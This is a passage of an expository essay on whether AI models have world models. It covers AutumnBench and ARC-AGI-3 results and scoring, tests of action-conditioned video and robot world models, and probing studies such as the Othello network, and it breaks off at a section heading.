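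Warrier and colleagues used WorldTest to build AutumnBench, which has 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each, 129 in total. Most of the grids have 16 × 16 coloured cells. Some of the worlds imitate growing plants or sandcastles, and others resemble Atari games or the strategy game Nim. A player can press one of four arrow keys, click on a cell, or do nothing for one time step. In 17 of the worlds, the same action in the same state can have different results. In 25, things visibly move even when the player does nothing, and two have a hidden process, such as a timer, that keeps running.

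In the first task, *masked frame prediction*, the player watches a recording in which part of the grid becomes hidden, then chooses which of six pictures shows the hidden part at the end of the recording. In *change detection*, one rule changes while the player is acting, and the player must name the first time step that the old rules could not have produced. In *planning*, the player must bring part of the grid into a target arrangement without using the reset button. Warrier and colleagues compare these tasks, respectively, to working out what is happening in a covered pot, noticing that somebody has reorganized the drawers, and planning a set of recipes.

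### How people and models did on AutumnBench

The researchers recruited 517 people online and first tested five models from 2025. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in March 2026. Each model got one attempt at each task.

| System | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
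| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| Random choices | 16.7% | – | 39.9% | – |

The human score of 90.2% combines the 80th-percentile scores from each task. Twenty people attempted each one, so a planning task that only five of them solved had a human score of 100%. The researchers used the 80th percentile because some online participants make little effort. This gives a fair estimate of what an attentive person can do, but the gap between the models and a typical participant is smaller than the gap between 40% and 90%.

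Random play reached the goal in 39.9% of planning attempts, more often than five of the six models. It had up to 1,000 steps per attempt, probably many more than the models used, since their complete histories were short. It always succeeded on nine of the 43 planning tasks and never on 13. The planning score therefore mixes tasks that random key presses can solve, given enough steps, with tasks that seem to require a plan.

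The change-detection scores are even weaker evidence of understanding. The scoring formula gives nothing for an answer before the change, but at least 0.2 points out of 1 for any answer after it, however late. Random play triggers the change in about 80% of these tasks within 1,000 steps. Someone who pressed keys at random for that long and then named the last step would average at least 16%, close to the models' scores. This may explain why the models' change-detection scores had little relation to their scores on other benchmarks. Warrier and colleagues suggest instead that other benchmarks don't test the counterfactual reasoning this task requires.

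A model can score low even if it has learned the rules, because it still has to search for a plan and infer what it can't see. A program that had the exact rules of every world did worse than the human composite on all three kinds of task. On planning tasks, for example, it searched only ten actions ahead.

To study the effect of more compute, Warrier and colleagues ranked the five original models by cost per task. Average scores rose with cost in 25 of the 43 worlds but not in the other 18. The researchers think this suggests limits that more compute won't overcome. But each step up in cost also meant switching models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compute. Overall scores don't follow cost closely either. o3 was the most expensive of the five and scored highest, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest, did better than the next two. Opus 4.6 later scored above zero in two worlds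 where every earlier model had failed all three tasks, but every model still scored zero in 12 worlds.

Changing the prompt could also affect scores. On tasks from eight worlds, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the original prompt and 6% with a version that another tool had rewritten to try to improve it. No single prompt was best for every model, but people scored much higher than the models whichever prompt was used.

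### Waiting and starting again

About one in eight of the distinct actions people tried while exploring were resets, and another one in eight were pauses in which they did nothing. For every model, resets and pauses together made up less than 7%. Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset button in 31 of the 43 worlds.

A reset lets a player repeat an experiment with one change. If the robot turns two knobs and the pot boils over, it can start again with the same pot and turn only one. People's actions just after a reset resembled those just before it, with an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the models' averages ranged from 0.19 to 0.36. Warrier and colleagues suspect that people were testing hypotheses, but note that only an experiment on exploration itself could show whether resets caused the higher scores.

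An AI system can pause while exploring to see what changes without its input. In one world, Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys, saw a blue cell move, and noted that the left key moved it right and the other keys moved it left. It then watched the recording for the test, in which the cell moved even when nobody pressed anything, so at least some of the movements it had attributed to its key presses would have happened anyway. It could have discovered this before the test by waiting for a few steps while exploring.

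Some of the models' difficulty arose during exploration. People triggered 92.5% of the rules in a typical world at least once while exploring, compared with 69% to 83% for the five original models. A model also tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more of the rules, though the correlations were modest (0.29 to 0.40).

### ARC-AGI-3's games without instructions

In WorldTest, the player at least knows what kind of test to expect, but in ARC-AGI-3 the player also has to discover the goal. The benchmark comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit whose two earlier benchmarks required systems to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The instructions to the model begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," but don't explain how to win.

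The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists four abilities that the benchmark's games require. *Exploration* means getting information by acting. *Modelling* means turning observations into a world model that predicts what will happen. *Goal-setting* means working out which future states are worth aiming for. *Planning and execution* means finding a route to those states and correcting it along the way. A single score covers all four abilities, so a player that never works out the goal can get the same score as one that knows the goal but can't plan.

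Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The Foundation tests leading models on another 55, called the semi-private set, and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition. Each game has a series of levels on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green for "go", so that players would need only basic ideas like objects, gravity and symmetry.

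The designers also tried to prevent players from winning by blind search. The first level of each game is easy, but they aimed to reject later levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. This filter could not rule out slower, more organized search, so they made the score depend on how many actions a player needs.

### Scoring a level

Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. For each level, it ranked the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and used the upper median as the human baseline. If four or five people completed a level, for example, the baseline was the third-lowest number. The system's score on a level is

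S = min(1.15, h / a)²,

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the system took. If the baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 40, it scores (20 / 40)², or 25%. Without the square, it would get 50%, which the Foundation thought too generous for such an inefficient solution. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

The limit of 1.15 stops a system from gaining too much from a trick that finishes a level in two moves. As written, the formula applies the limit before squaring, so a level score can reach 132%, but the same report elsewhere gives the maximum as 115%. The Foundation also stops a run after five times the median number of actions humans took on a level, so any completed level scores roughly 4% or more.

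Later levels count for more because they combine what the player should have learned earlier. The score for a game is

E = min( Σ l over completed levels / Σ l over all levels, Σ (l × S) / Σ l over all levels ),

where l is the number of the level and S is zero for levels the system didn't complete. Suppose a system matches the human baseline on level 1 of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on levels 2 and 3, and never completes level 4. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15%, although it completed 60% of the levels. The first term in the formula limits its score to 6 / 15, or 40%, however quickly it finishes those three levels. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

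A system can therefore complete some levels and still score very low. One that completed only the first level of every five-level game, using twice as many actions as people, would score about 1.7%.

### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for leading AI when the benchmark was released on 25 March 2026. The technical report gave scores of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.2% for GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for Grok 4.20. Scores barely changed with the next model releases. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

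Opus 4.6 had scored 39.9% on AutumnBench, which gives a very different impression of the model than its ARC-AGI-3 score. AutumnBench states the goal of each task, and its scores include some credit that random play could earn. ARC-AGI-3 hides the goal and penalizes every wasted action. The scores are hard to compare for a model near the bottom of both scales.

The ARC Prize Foundation also studied why models failed. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote out a winning strategy for each public game and had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. In June 2026, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Opus 4.8 had begun to interpret the games as systems of objects rather than as pictures. The model succeeded on early levels but still committed to a wrong sub-goal, partly because it failed to revise a hypothesis.

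Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum score in September. The scores below for July and from October onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
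| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The list doesn't give the harness used for each later score. Its entry for GPT-6 is from the Provider Adapter harness, so the other scores near 100% may be too. The table therefore doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon explores better than Astra did in the standard harness.

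Many models are still far behind. In October and November, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%. Yet Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation's previous benchmark, which provides examples and doesn't require exploration. A model can evidently be good at inferring rules from examples it is given and still do very badly when it has to find its own.

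### What the two harnesses measure

The Foundation originally wanted to test models with as little surrounding software, or "harness", as possible, because people can design a harness that handles much of the task for the model. In one version of a public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness evidently helped with some kinds of game but did not make the model better at exploring in general.

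But even a minimal harness affects what a model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) pointed out that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for only about 40 frames at one character per cell.

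OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its private reasoning and summarized old messages (*compaction*) instead of losing them. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

François Chollet, a co-founder of the Foundation, accepted that these settings were fair because any customer could use them and nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet still saw "a potential parity issue" if each company's model ran with different settings, but thought this was acceptable as long as the settings and costs were reported.

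ARC Prize's testing policy now includes two harnesses. The *standard* harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, so it measures how well a model can explore when it must also decide what to write down. The *Provider Adapter* harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses its developer's compaction, which measures how well the model explores with the memory system its developer intended.

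GPT-6 Astra's scores depended heavily on the harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness, depending on its reasoning setting. In the Provider Adapter harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Even with reasoning set to "none", its score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. The model presumably had little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so better handling of the history may account for much of the increase. Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences among the high scores mean little.

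The Foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. That is a reasonable demand for such a system, but the higher score is better evidence about whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game, because people also keep their thoughts from one move to the next. Astra's lower score in the standard harness shows that it often failed to write down what it would need later, not that it could never work out the rules.

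### The notes Astra wrote

Astra developed its own shorthand to track the games. In one game, where controls change the lengths of coloured parts, it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. It also listed the coordinates of the control for each operation. In another game, it recorded the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it translated games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections.

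The notes keep the current state, the effects of actions and the plan separate, as one would expect of a system with an explicit world model. By themselves, they don't show that Astra used them to choose its actions. A tester could check this by changing one coordinate in the notes and seeing whether Astra clicked in the wrong place.

Astra's efficiency makes it less likely that the notes were just commentary. In the Provider Adapter harness, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might need much more exploration than people to solve the games. A system that relied on trial and error would normally need many extra actions, as some models seemed to in Allen's physics puzzles. Astra must have learned a good deal from each action.

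The best evidence comes from a harness called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs to find a path, handle combat and model the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. A program that predicts the next state is a world model that a tester can read and run. Writing such programs comes closer to meeting Freeborn's requirement that the system itself derive predictions from its model, if the programs count as part of the system.

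However, ARC-AGI-3 has no prediction questions. A player can win without learning about the parts of a game that don't affect winning, whereas AutumnBench can include questions about those parts. Warrier and colleagues report results for no model newer than Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, so their results can't show whether models as strong as Astra would also do well on AutumnBench's wider range of questions.

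### From the games to a kitchen

The Foundation called Astra's result a major milestone but didn't claim that Astra was an AGI. It noted that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, because they have a narrow format, deterministic rules and fixed goals.

Learning takes far fewer trials in a deterministic environment. If pressing a button in a given state always has the same result, one press is enough to learn it. If a pot boils over 1% of the time, the robot would have to watch a hundred pots on average to see it happen once. The games also wait while the player thinks, whereas a pot may boil over while the robot is deciding.

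Counting actions also leaves out the cost of computation. Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $340 per game. The Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. Astra learned from less experience than people did, but it cost much more. That could still be worthwhile for a robot that might break something each time it experiments.

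Some of the improvement since March may have come from practice on similar games. The technical report argues that developers can beat a benchmark by generating huge numbers of similar tasks and training on them. It says this probably happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used the earlier benchmarks' numbering of colours although the prompt had not mentioned it. Keeping the games private doesn't prevent such practice, so the Foundation also tried to make the private games unlike the public ones.

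### Is the comparison with people fair?

The launch announcement's claim that people score 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. This is compatible with the 100% figure, which doesn't measure how well a typical person does.

The way the Foundation chose the games also favoured people. It tested 414 candidates, and if fewer than two people could complete a game, the designers had to revise it before including it. They had no similar rule to keep games that AI systems found easy. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to find what people can do and machines can't, but it means the original gap partly resulted from the selection.

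The human baseline is also demanding because it excludes everyone who failed to complete a level, so Astra has to outperform a typical successful player to beat it. The March comparison of 100% for people with below 1% for AI was therefore unflattering to the models. Astra's later lead is, if anything, more impressive than a lead over the average tester would be.

Other differences may have helped Astra. The testers received $5 for each game they completed, regardless of how many actions they took. Some restarted levels to improve their efficiency, but others had little reason to spend time working out how to use fewer actions. Like the testers, the models weren't told how they would be scored, but at its higher settings Astra still reasoned at length before acting. In PRO-LONG, Astra also had programming tools, which the testers didn't, so ARC Prize treats those results separately. However,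 the models' task may have been harder because they received the games as text, while people saw them as pictures.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* released data from 458 participants, which lets others calculate different baselines. But an average from the public games, like OpenAI's 48%, may not apply to the semi-private ones. The technical report describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, but people may find different games difficult than models do. A better comparison of efficiency would test people on the same semi-private games as the models and pay them more for using fewer actions.

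## Do video and robot models predict physical consequences correctly?

To work in a kitchen, a robot also has to predict the results of physical contact, such as whether a knife will stay in its gripper. It can try to do this with an *action-conditioned video model*, which takes an image of the scene and a list of planned movements, then generates a video of what should follow. Developers also want to use these models to create training data and to test control programs without breaking anything. These uses all require the video to show what the movements would really do. The models in Allen's physics puzzles often made wrong predictions about actions that worked, so success at a task doesn't establish that a model's predictions are correct. Researchers therefore test the predictions directly.

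### Why a realistic video can be wrong

Many researchers judge generated video by how closely it resembles real video. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), common measures include mean squared error, which compares frames pixel by pixel, and Fréchet Video Distance, which compares whole sets of videos. Either measure can fail to detect that a video shows a physically wrong outcome.

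Mean squared error can be lower for a frame that gets the physical outcome wrong than for one that gets it right. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a generated frame shows a knife in the gripper when the real knife is still on the counter. If this makes 2% of the pixels wrong by 0.5, the mean squared error is 0.02 × 0.5², or 0.005. A frame that put the knife in the right place but was 0.1 too bright everywhere would have twice the error, 0.01. Comparing sets of videos can also miss wrong predictions. If 60 of 100 real grasps succeed, a model can match the real set by showing 60 successes, even if it shows them for the wrong grasps.

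Psychologists test infants' grasp of physics by showing them a possible event and a similar impossible one, and checking whether they look longer at the impossible one. Researchers can test a model similarly by comparing its prediction errors on the two events. For example, two clips show a ball rolling behind a screen. When the screen lifts, the ball is still there in the first clip but gone in the second. A model that predicts hidden objects will persist should make a larger error on the second clip.

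A model could pass every test of this kind and still be useless to a robot. A successful grasp and a missed one are both physically possible, and the model has to predict which one a particular movement will produce.

### Seeing the scene and predicting what comes next

*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) introduced WM-ABench, which tests models that take in images and answer in words. In its prediction questions, the model must pick the state that follows an action. The wrong options come from running a simulator with a different action, or with the same action from a different starting scene, so they are physically possible too. Other questions test only perception, such as judging which object is larger or moving faster.

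Of the 11 models tested on the full benchmark, Qwen2-VL had the highest averages, 67.7% on perception and 47.5% on prediction. Most of the difficulty in prediction did not come from misreading the scene. Gao and colleagues rescored four models' answers about dropping, sliding and colliding objects, counting only the cases in which the model had perceived the scene correctly, and accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +4.0 percentage points.

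Models that predicted well in one setting didn't always do so in another. Qwen2-VL correctly predicted the result of dropping an object 95.3% of the time in one simulator and 59.2% in another. Gao and colleagues also tested four newer models on smaller samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored 81% to 85% on a driving task, compared with 60% for GPT-4o and 98% for people. However, the newer models improved little on questions that combined several actions. All 15 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to the best current systems.

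### Does the scene respond?

*Omni-WorldBench* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests models that generate video. It contains 1,068 prompts, most of which pair a description of an event with a starting picture, and sorts them by how far the effects should spread. At the first level, only the acting object changes. At the second, one object affects another, as when a campfire heats a metal rod. At the third, an action affects several objects, as when someone tidies a room.

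Part of the score measures whether the right things change, whether everything else stays put, and whether events happen in the right order. For example, four events form six pairs, so a video that gets five pairs in the right order scores 83% for order. Of 18 models, Alibaba's Wan2.2 had the highest overall score, 75.92%. The overall score also covers image quality and camera control, so 75.92% is not the share of consequences the model got right.

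Many of the prompts also state the outcome. If the text says that a robot arm grasps a marker and places it in a pen holder, the model only has to illustrate the sentence. *WorldExam* (2026) criticizes most benchmarks for interactive video models on the same grounds, because they check whether the video follows its instructions. A better prompt in Wu and colleagues' collection describes a person looking at a phone and walking briskly towards a closed glass door, so the model has to predict what happens next.

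Another way to check a generated video is to have a robot copy it. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) used a second program to work out which movements would have produced each video, then had a real robot carry them out. The success rate was about 0% for most models and 40.74% for the best. Some of these failures may come from the second program, which has to recover precise movements from pictures.

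### Comparing the video with a real robot

The most direct check is to give a model the starting picture and exact movements from a real recording, then compare the video it generates with the recording. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) did this with seven models and 335 recordings. In the recordings, human hands and two kinds of robot picked up fruit, hung towels, poured coloured water and opened drawers. Most recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts, roughly 40% of which failed.

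The overall score is the average of three others. For *physical correctness*, GPT-5.5 lists facts visible at the end of each real attempt, such as "The banana is on the table", and checks whether they hold in the generated frame. *Spatial alignment* measures whether the arm and the handled objects are in the right places throughout, and the third score measures whether they look right. These are the results for one of the robots, the two-armed AgiBot G2:

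| Model | Physical correctness, first 30 seconds | Physical correctness, full recording | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 35.0 |

*World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O’Shei, 2026) opens with an example in which the generated video shows a gripper lifting a piece of fruit that the real gripper missed. O’Shei writes that the seven models "routinely make this category of error", but the paper doesn't report how often any model turned a miss into a success.

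Every model tested placed the arm more accurately than the objects. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the arm and 45.4 for the objects. NVIDIA, which makes Cosmos 3, reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had ranked a version of it as the best open-source model for turning images into video, so poor visual quality does not explain its trouble with objects. The arm is easier to predict because the model receives the arm's movements as input, but it has to work out where the objects will go.

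The 44-point gap probably exaggerates the difference, however. The alignment score falls when the matching software finds few points to compare, as with small objects. In one of the paper's checks, the main camera view apparently matched the real recording exactly but scored only 69.9 for alignment. The arm scored 100, so the object must have scored about 40. Cosmos 3's 45.4 therefore doesn't mean it misplaced objects more than half the time. To reach its combined alignment score of 81.4, GE-Sim 2.0 must have averaged at least 62 for objects, so Cosmos 3 could still have done better.

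Physical correctness is a better guide to outcomes, but it can score wrong predictions too highly. If a robot misses one of four fruits and the model's video shows it picking that one up, the model can still score 75% because the other three fruits were untouched. GPT-5.5 also seems to have accepted some wrong outcomes. In 40 cases, Duan and colleagues replaced the correct final frame with one from the end of the previous attempt, which should have contradicted the listed fact. The score should have fallen to zero, but it fell by only 68% on average.

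### Why show a miss as a success?

O'Shei blames the training data. People usually record robots to teach them a task, so in most recordings a gripper that closes near an object then lifts it. A model that can't tell from the picture whether the gripper has made contact will be right most often if it shows a lift. Duan and colleagues tried to guard against this by including failures as about 20% of the attempts in their AgiBot training data. A model that always showed success would still be right about 80% of the time on that data, but only about 60% on the test recordings.

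This explanation is plausible but untested, since Duan and colleagues didn't train the same model with different shares of failures in its data. The model also sometimes predicts failure when the real robot succeeded. In one case, the robot had closed every drawer, but the model showed one open, even though its spatial alignment score was 80.8. Poor resolution may contribute to the errors. IRASim's frames are only 320 × 256 pixels, so the gap between a gripper and a fruit might be a pixel or two wide.

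False successes would mislead a developer who used the model to judge a control program. If the program really misses 40 of 100 grasps and the model shows half of those misses as successes, the developer will think the program succeeds 80% of the time instead of 60%.

### Why errors at contact compound

Whether a gripper lifts an apple or leaves it on the table can depend on a few millimetres, so a small prediction error at the moment of contact can become a large one a second later. Cosmos 3 generates 16 frames at a time and starts each batch from the last frame of the previous one, without a new observation of the real scene, so the error carries into later batches.

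Suppose the real robot misses an apple and reaches down to try again, but the model has already shown the apple in the gripper. Given the movements for the second attempt, the model might show the apple being pushed into the table, or it might make another apple appear. In either case, the next batch starts from a scene that doesn't match the real one.

Errors in predicting the arm itself also lower the scores over time. Ctrl-World's score for the arm alone, measured across three cameras, dropped from 65.6 in the first 30 seconds to 39.3 over the full recordings. GE-Sim 2.0's score fell much less. It receives the arm's planned path drawn onto the camera image and was originally trained on an earlier AgiBot robot, but Duan and colleagues can't say which of its differences from the other models helped. Its lead over the next best model in the first 30 seconds was smaller on the other robot,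 at 7 points instead of about 20.

The decline is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to judge a whole two-minute task from generated video than for a robot that carries out one step, looks again and replans. The robot relies on only the first part of each forecast.

### New colours, same physics

Some world models predict without generating pictures. An *encoder* turns the camera image into a list of numbers, and a *predictor* estimates how an action will change them. To plan, the system looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to the encoder's numbers for a picture of the goal.

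In May 2026, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (*stable-worldmodel*) tested three such models on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They changed the colours but not how anything moved.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |

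LeWM and PLDM clearly depended on colours that have no effect on the physics. DINO-WM lost only two points when the agent changed colour, but it was already failing most of the time. In an earlier version of the benchmark, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026), DINO-WM succeeded 94% of the time with goals from expert demonstrations and 12% with goals from random play, with nothing recoloured. Comparing the 94% with DINO-WM's 18% for a new agent colour would therefore wrongly attribute the failure to colour.

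The same systems can behave differently on another task. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) found that on a cube-moving task, DINO-WM stayed close to its normal success rate under every visual change. LeWM still worked with a new cube colour, but its success rate fell to about 48%, the rate for random actions, when the background colour or camera angle changed. Training can also reduce this sensitivity to visual changes. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) used an encoder designed to ignore features that don't affect what happens next. On a maze task, the model's success rate was between 2.6% lower and 10.3% higher with new backgrounds than with the original one.

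A small visual change can harm an agent's performance more than a larger one. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), new lighting in a set of virtual houses shifted the image's colours by about five grey levels and left a trained agent's success rate at 95%. Changing the goal object's appearance shifted the colours by only about one level, but success fell from 94% to 58%. The agent may have failed to recognize its goal, in which case the drop would not measure its understanding of physics.

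The failures on Push-T are similarly ambiguous. If changing the agent's colour makes the encoder output unfamiliar values, the predictor starts from a false description of the scene, and the plan can fail even if the predictor has correctly learned how blocks move. Prediction error doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because Maes and colleagues found that it was similar for successful and failed plans. Testing whether the block's position can still be read from the encoder's output after the colours change would be more informative.

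## What can be learned by looking inside the network?

Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether the encoder in the Push-T tests still represents the block's position. This kind of evidence matters most on a model-based account of understanding, and they usually collect it with a probe.

### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the household robot's network represents where the knives are. She runs the network on 1,000 recorded evenings and saves its *activations*, the numbers that one layer produces, perhaps 512 for each evening. She labels each evening "drawer" or "shelf". She then trains a *linear probe* on 800 of the evenings. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "shelf" if the total is above zero. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the network. Finally, she tests the probe on the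 other 200.

The probe's score means little by itself. If the knives are in the drawer on 90% of evenings, a probe that always answers "drawer" scores 90%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input could predict:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

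In one of Garg's experiments, a network combined the results of several studies. When the data changed, a probe's score for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, where 1 would be perfect, but the new data also contained less information about that quantity. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so its lower score is not evidence that the network had stopped representing the quantity.

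Even a high share doesn't show that the network uses the information. If the robot's camera shows an open drawer, traces of that image can pass through the network without affecting any action. A more complex, nonlinear probe adds another problem because it can do its own calculations. It might compute where the knives are from pieces of information that the network never combined.

To test whether the network uses the information the probe found, the researcher can add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations, which changes the probe's output from "drawer" to "shelf", and then let the rest of the network run. If the robot now reaches for the shelf, the network was using something the probe had found. If the robot still reaches for the drawer, the result is less informative, because the network may store the location in more than one way. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*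 found that changing the direction of motion represented in video models required steering dozens of probe directions together.

### The Othello network

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on discs all over the board.

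In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares, such as "E3", with no rules and no picture of a board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorizing whole games can't explain this, because a network trained without any game beginning with C5, one of the four possible openings, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

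The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this left open the possibility that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, had computed the board.

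Editing the activations gave better evidence. Li and colleagues changed them until the probe's output showed one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 boards, the network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 for its predictions before the edit. Each wrong prediction counts as two errors, the illegal move predicted and the legal move missed, so the network made about one wrong prediction for every 17 boards. The average was even lower, at 0.06 errors, on boards that no legal game could produce. The network can't have learned what usually follows those boards, because they never occurred in its training data.

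Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. Instead of labelling each disc black or white, they labelled it "mine" or "yours", according to whose turn it was. Linear probes then reached up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for the colours. The network's signal for "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe with fixed weights can't reliably read a disc's colour from it.

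This largely answers the worry about the probe, since a weighted sum is too simple to work out an Othello board from a list of moves. Adding the probe's direction to the activations also changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier, more complicated edits, with 0.10 errors per board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all had learned the board's layout.

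### One board or many small rules?

The Othello network can't update the board after every move, as a person following a game would. Nanda and colleagues note that each update would take a layer, and the network has only eight layers, while a game can last 60 moves.

The network seems to combine many local rules. For example, one neuron activates when a player has just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the network's internal representation of the board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The rule is also sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the result.

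The network also does not always work out the board before the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, so a cruder method of predicting moves may be good enough. But editing the network's representation of the board in late positions changed the predicted moves, with 0.112 errors per board, so the network apparently uses the board as well.

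These findings are evidence against the network having one compact rule for how the board changes, but the edits still show that it represents the board and uses that representation. Whether it has one rule or many local ones matters for reliability, because a collection of local rules can fail wherever one is missing. Such a collection would be much like the patchwork that Freeborn expects most networks to learn.

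### Streets that don't exist

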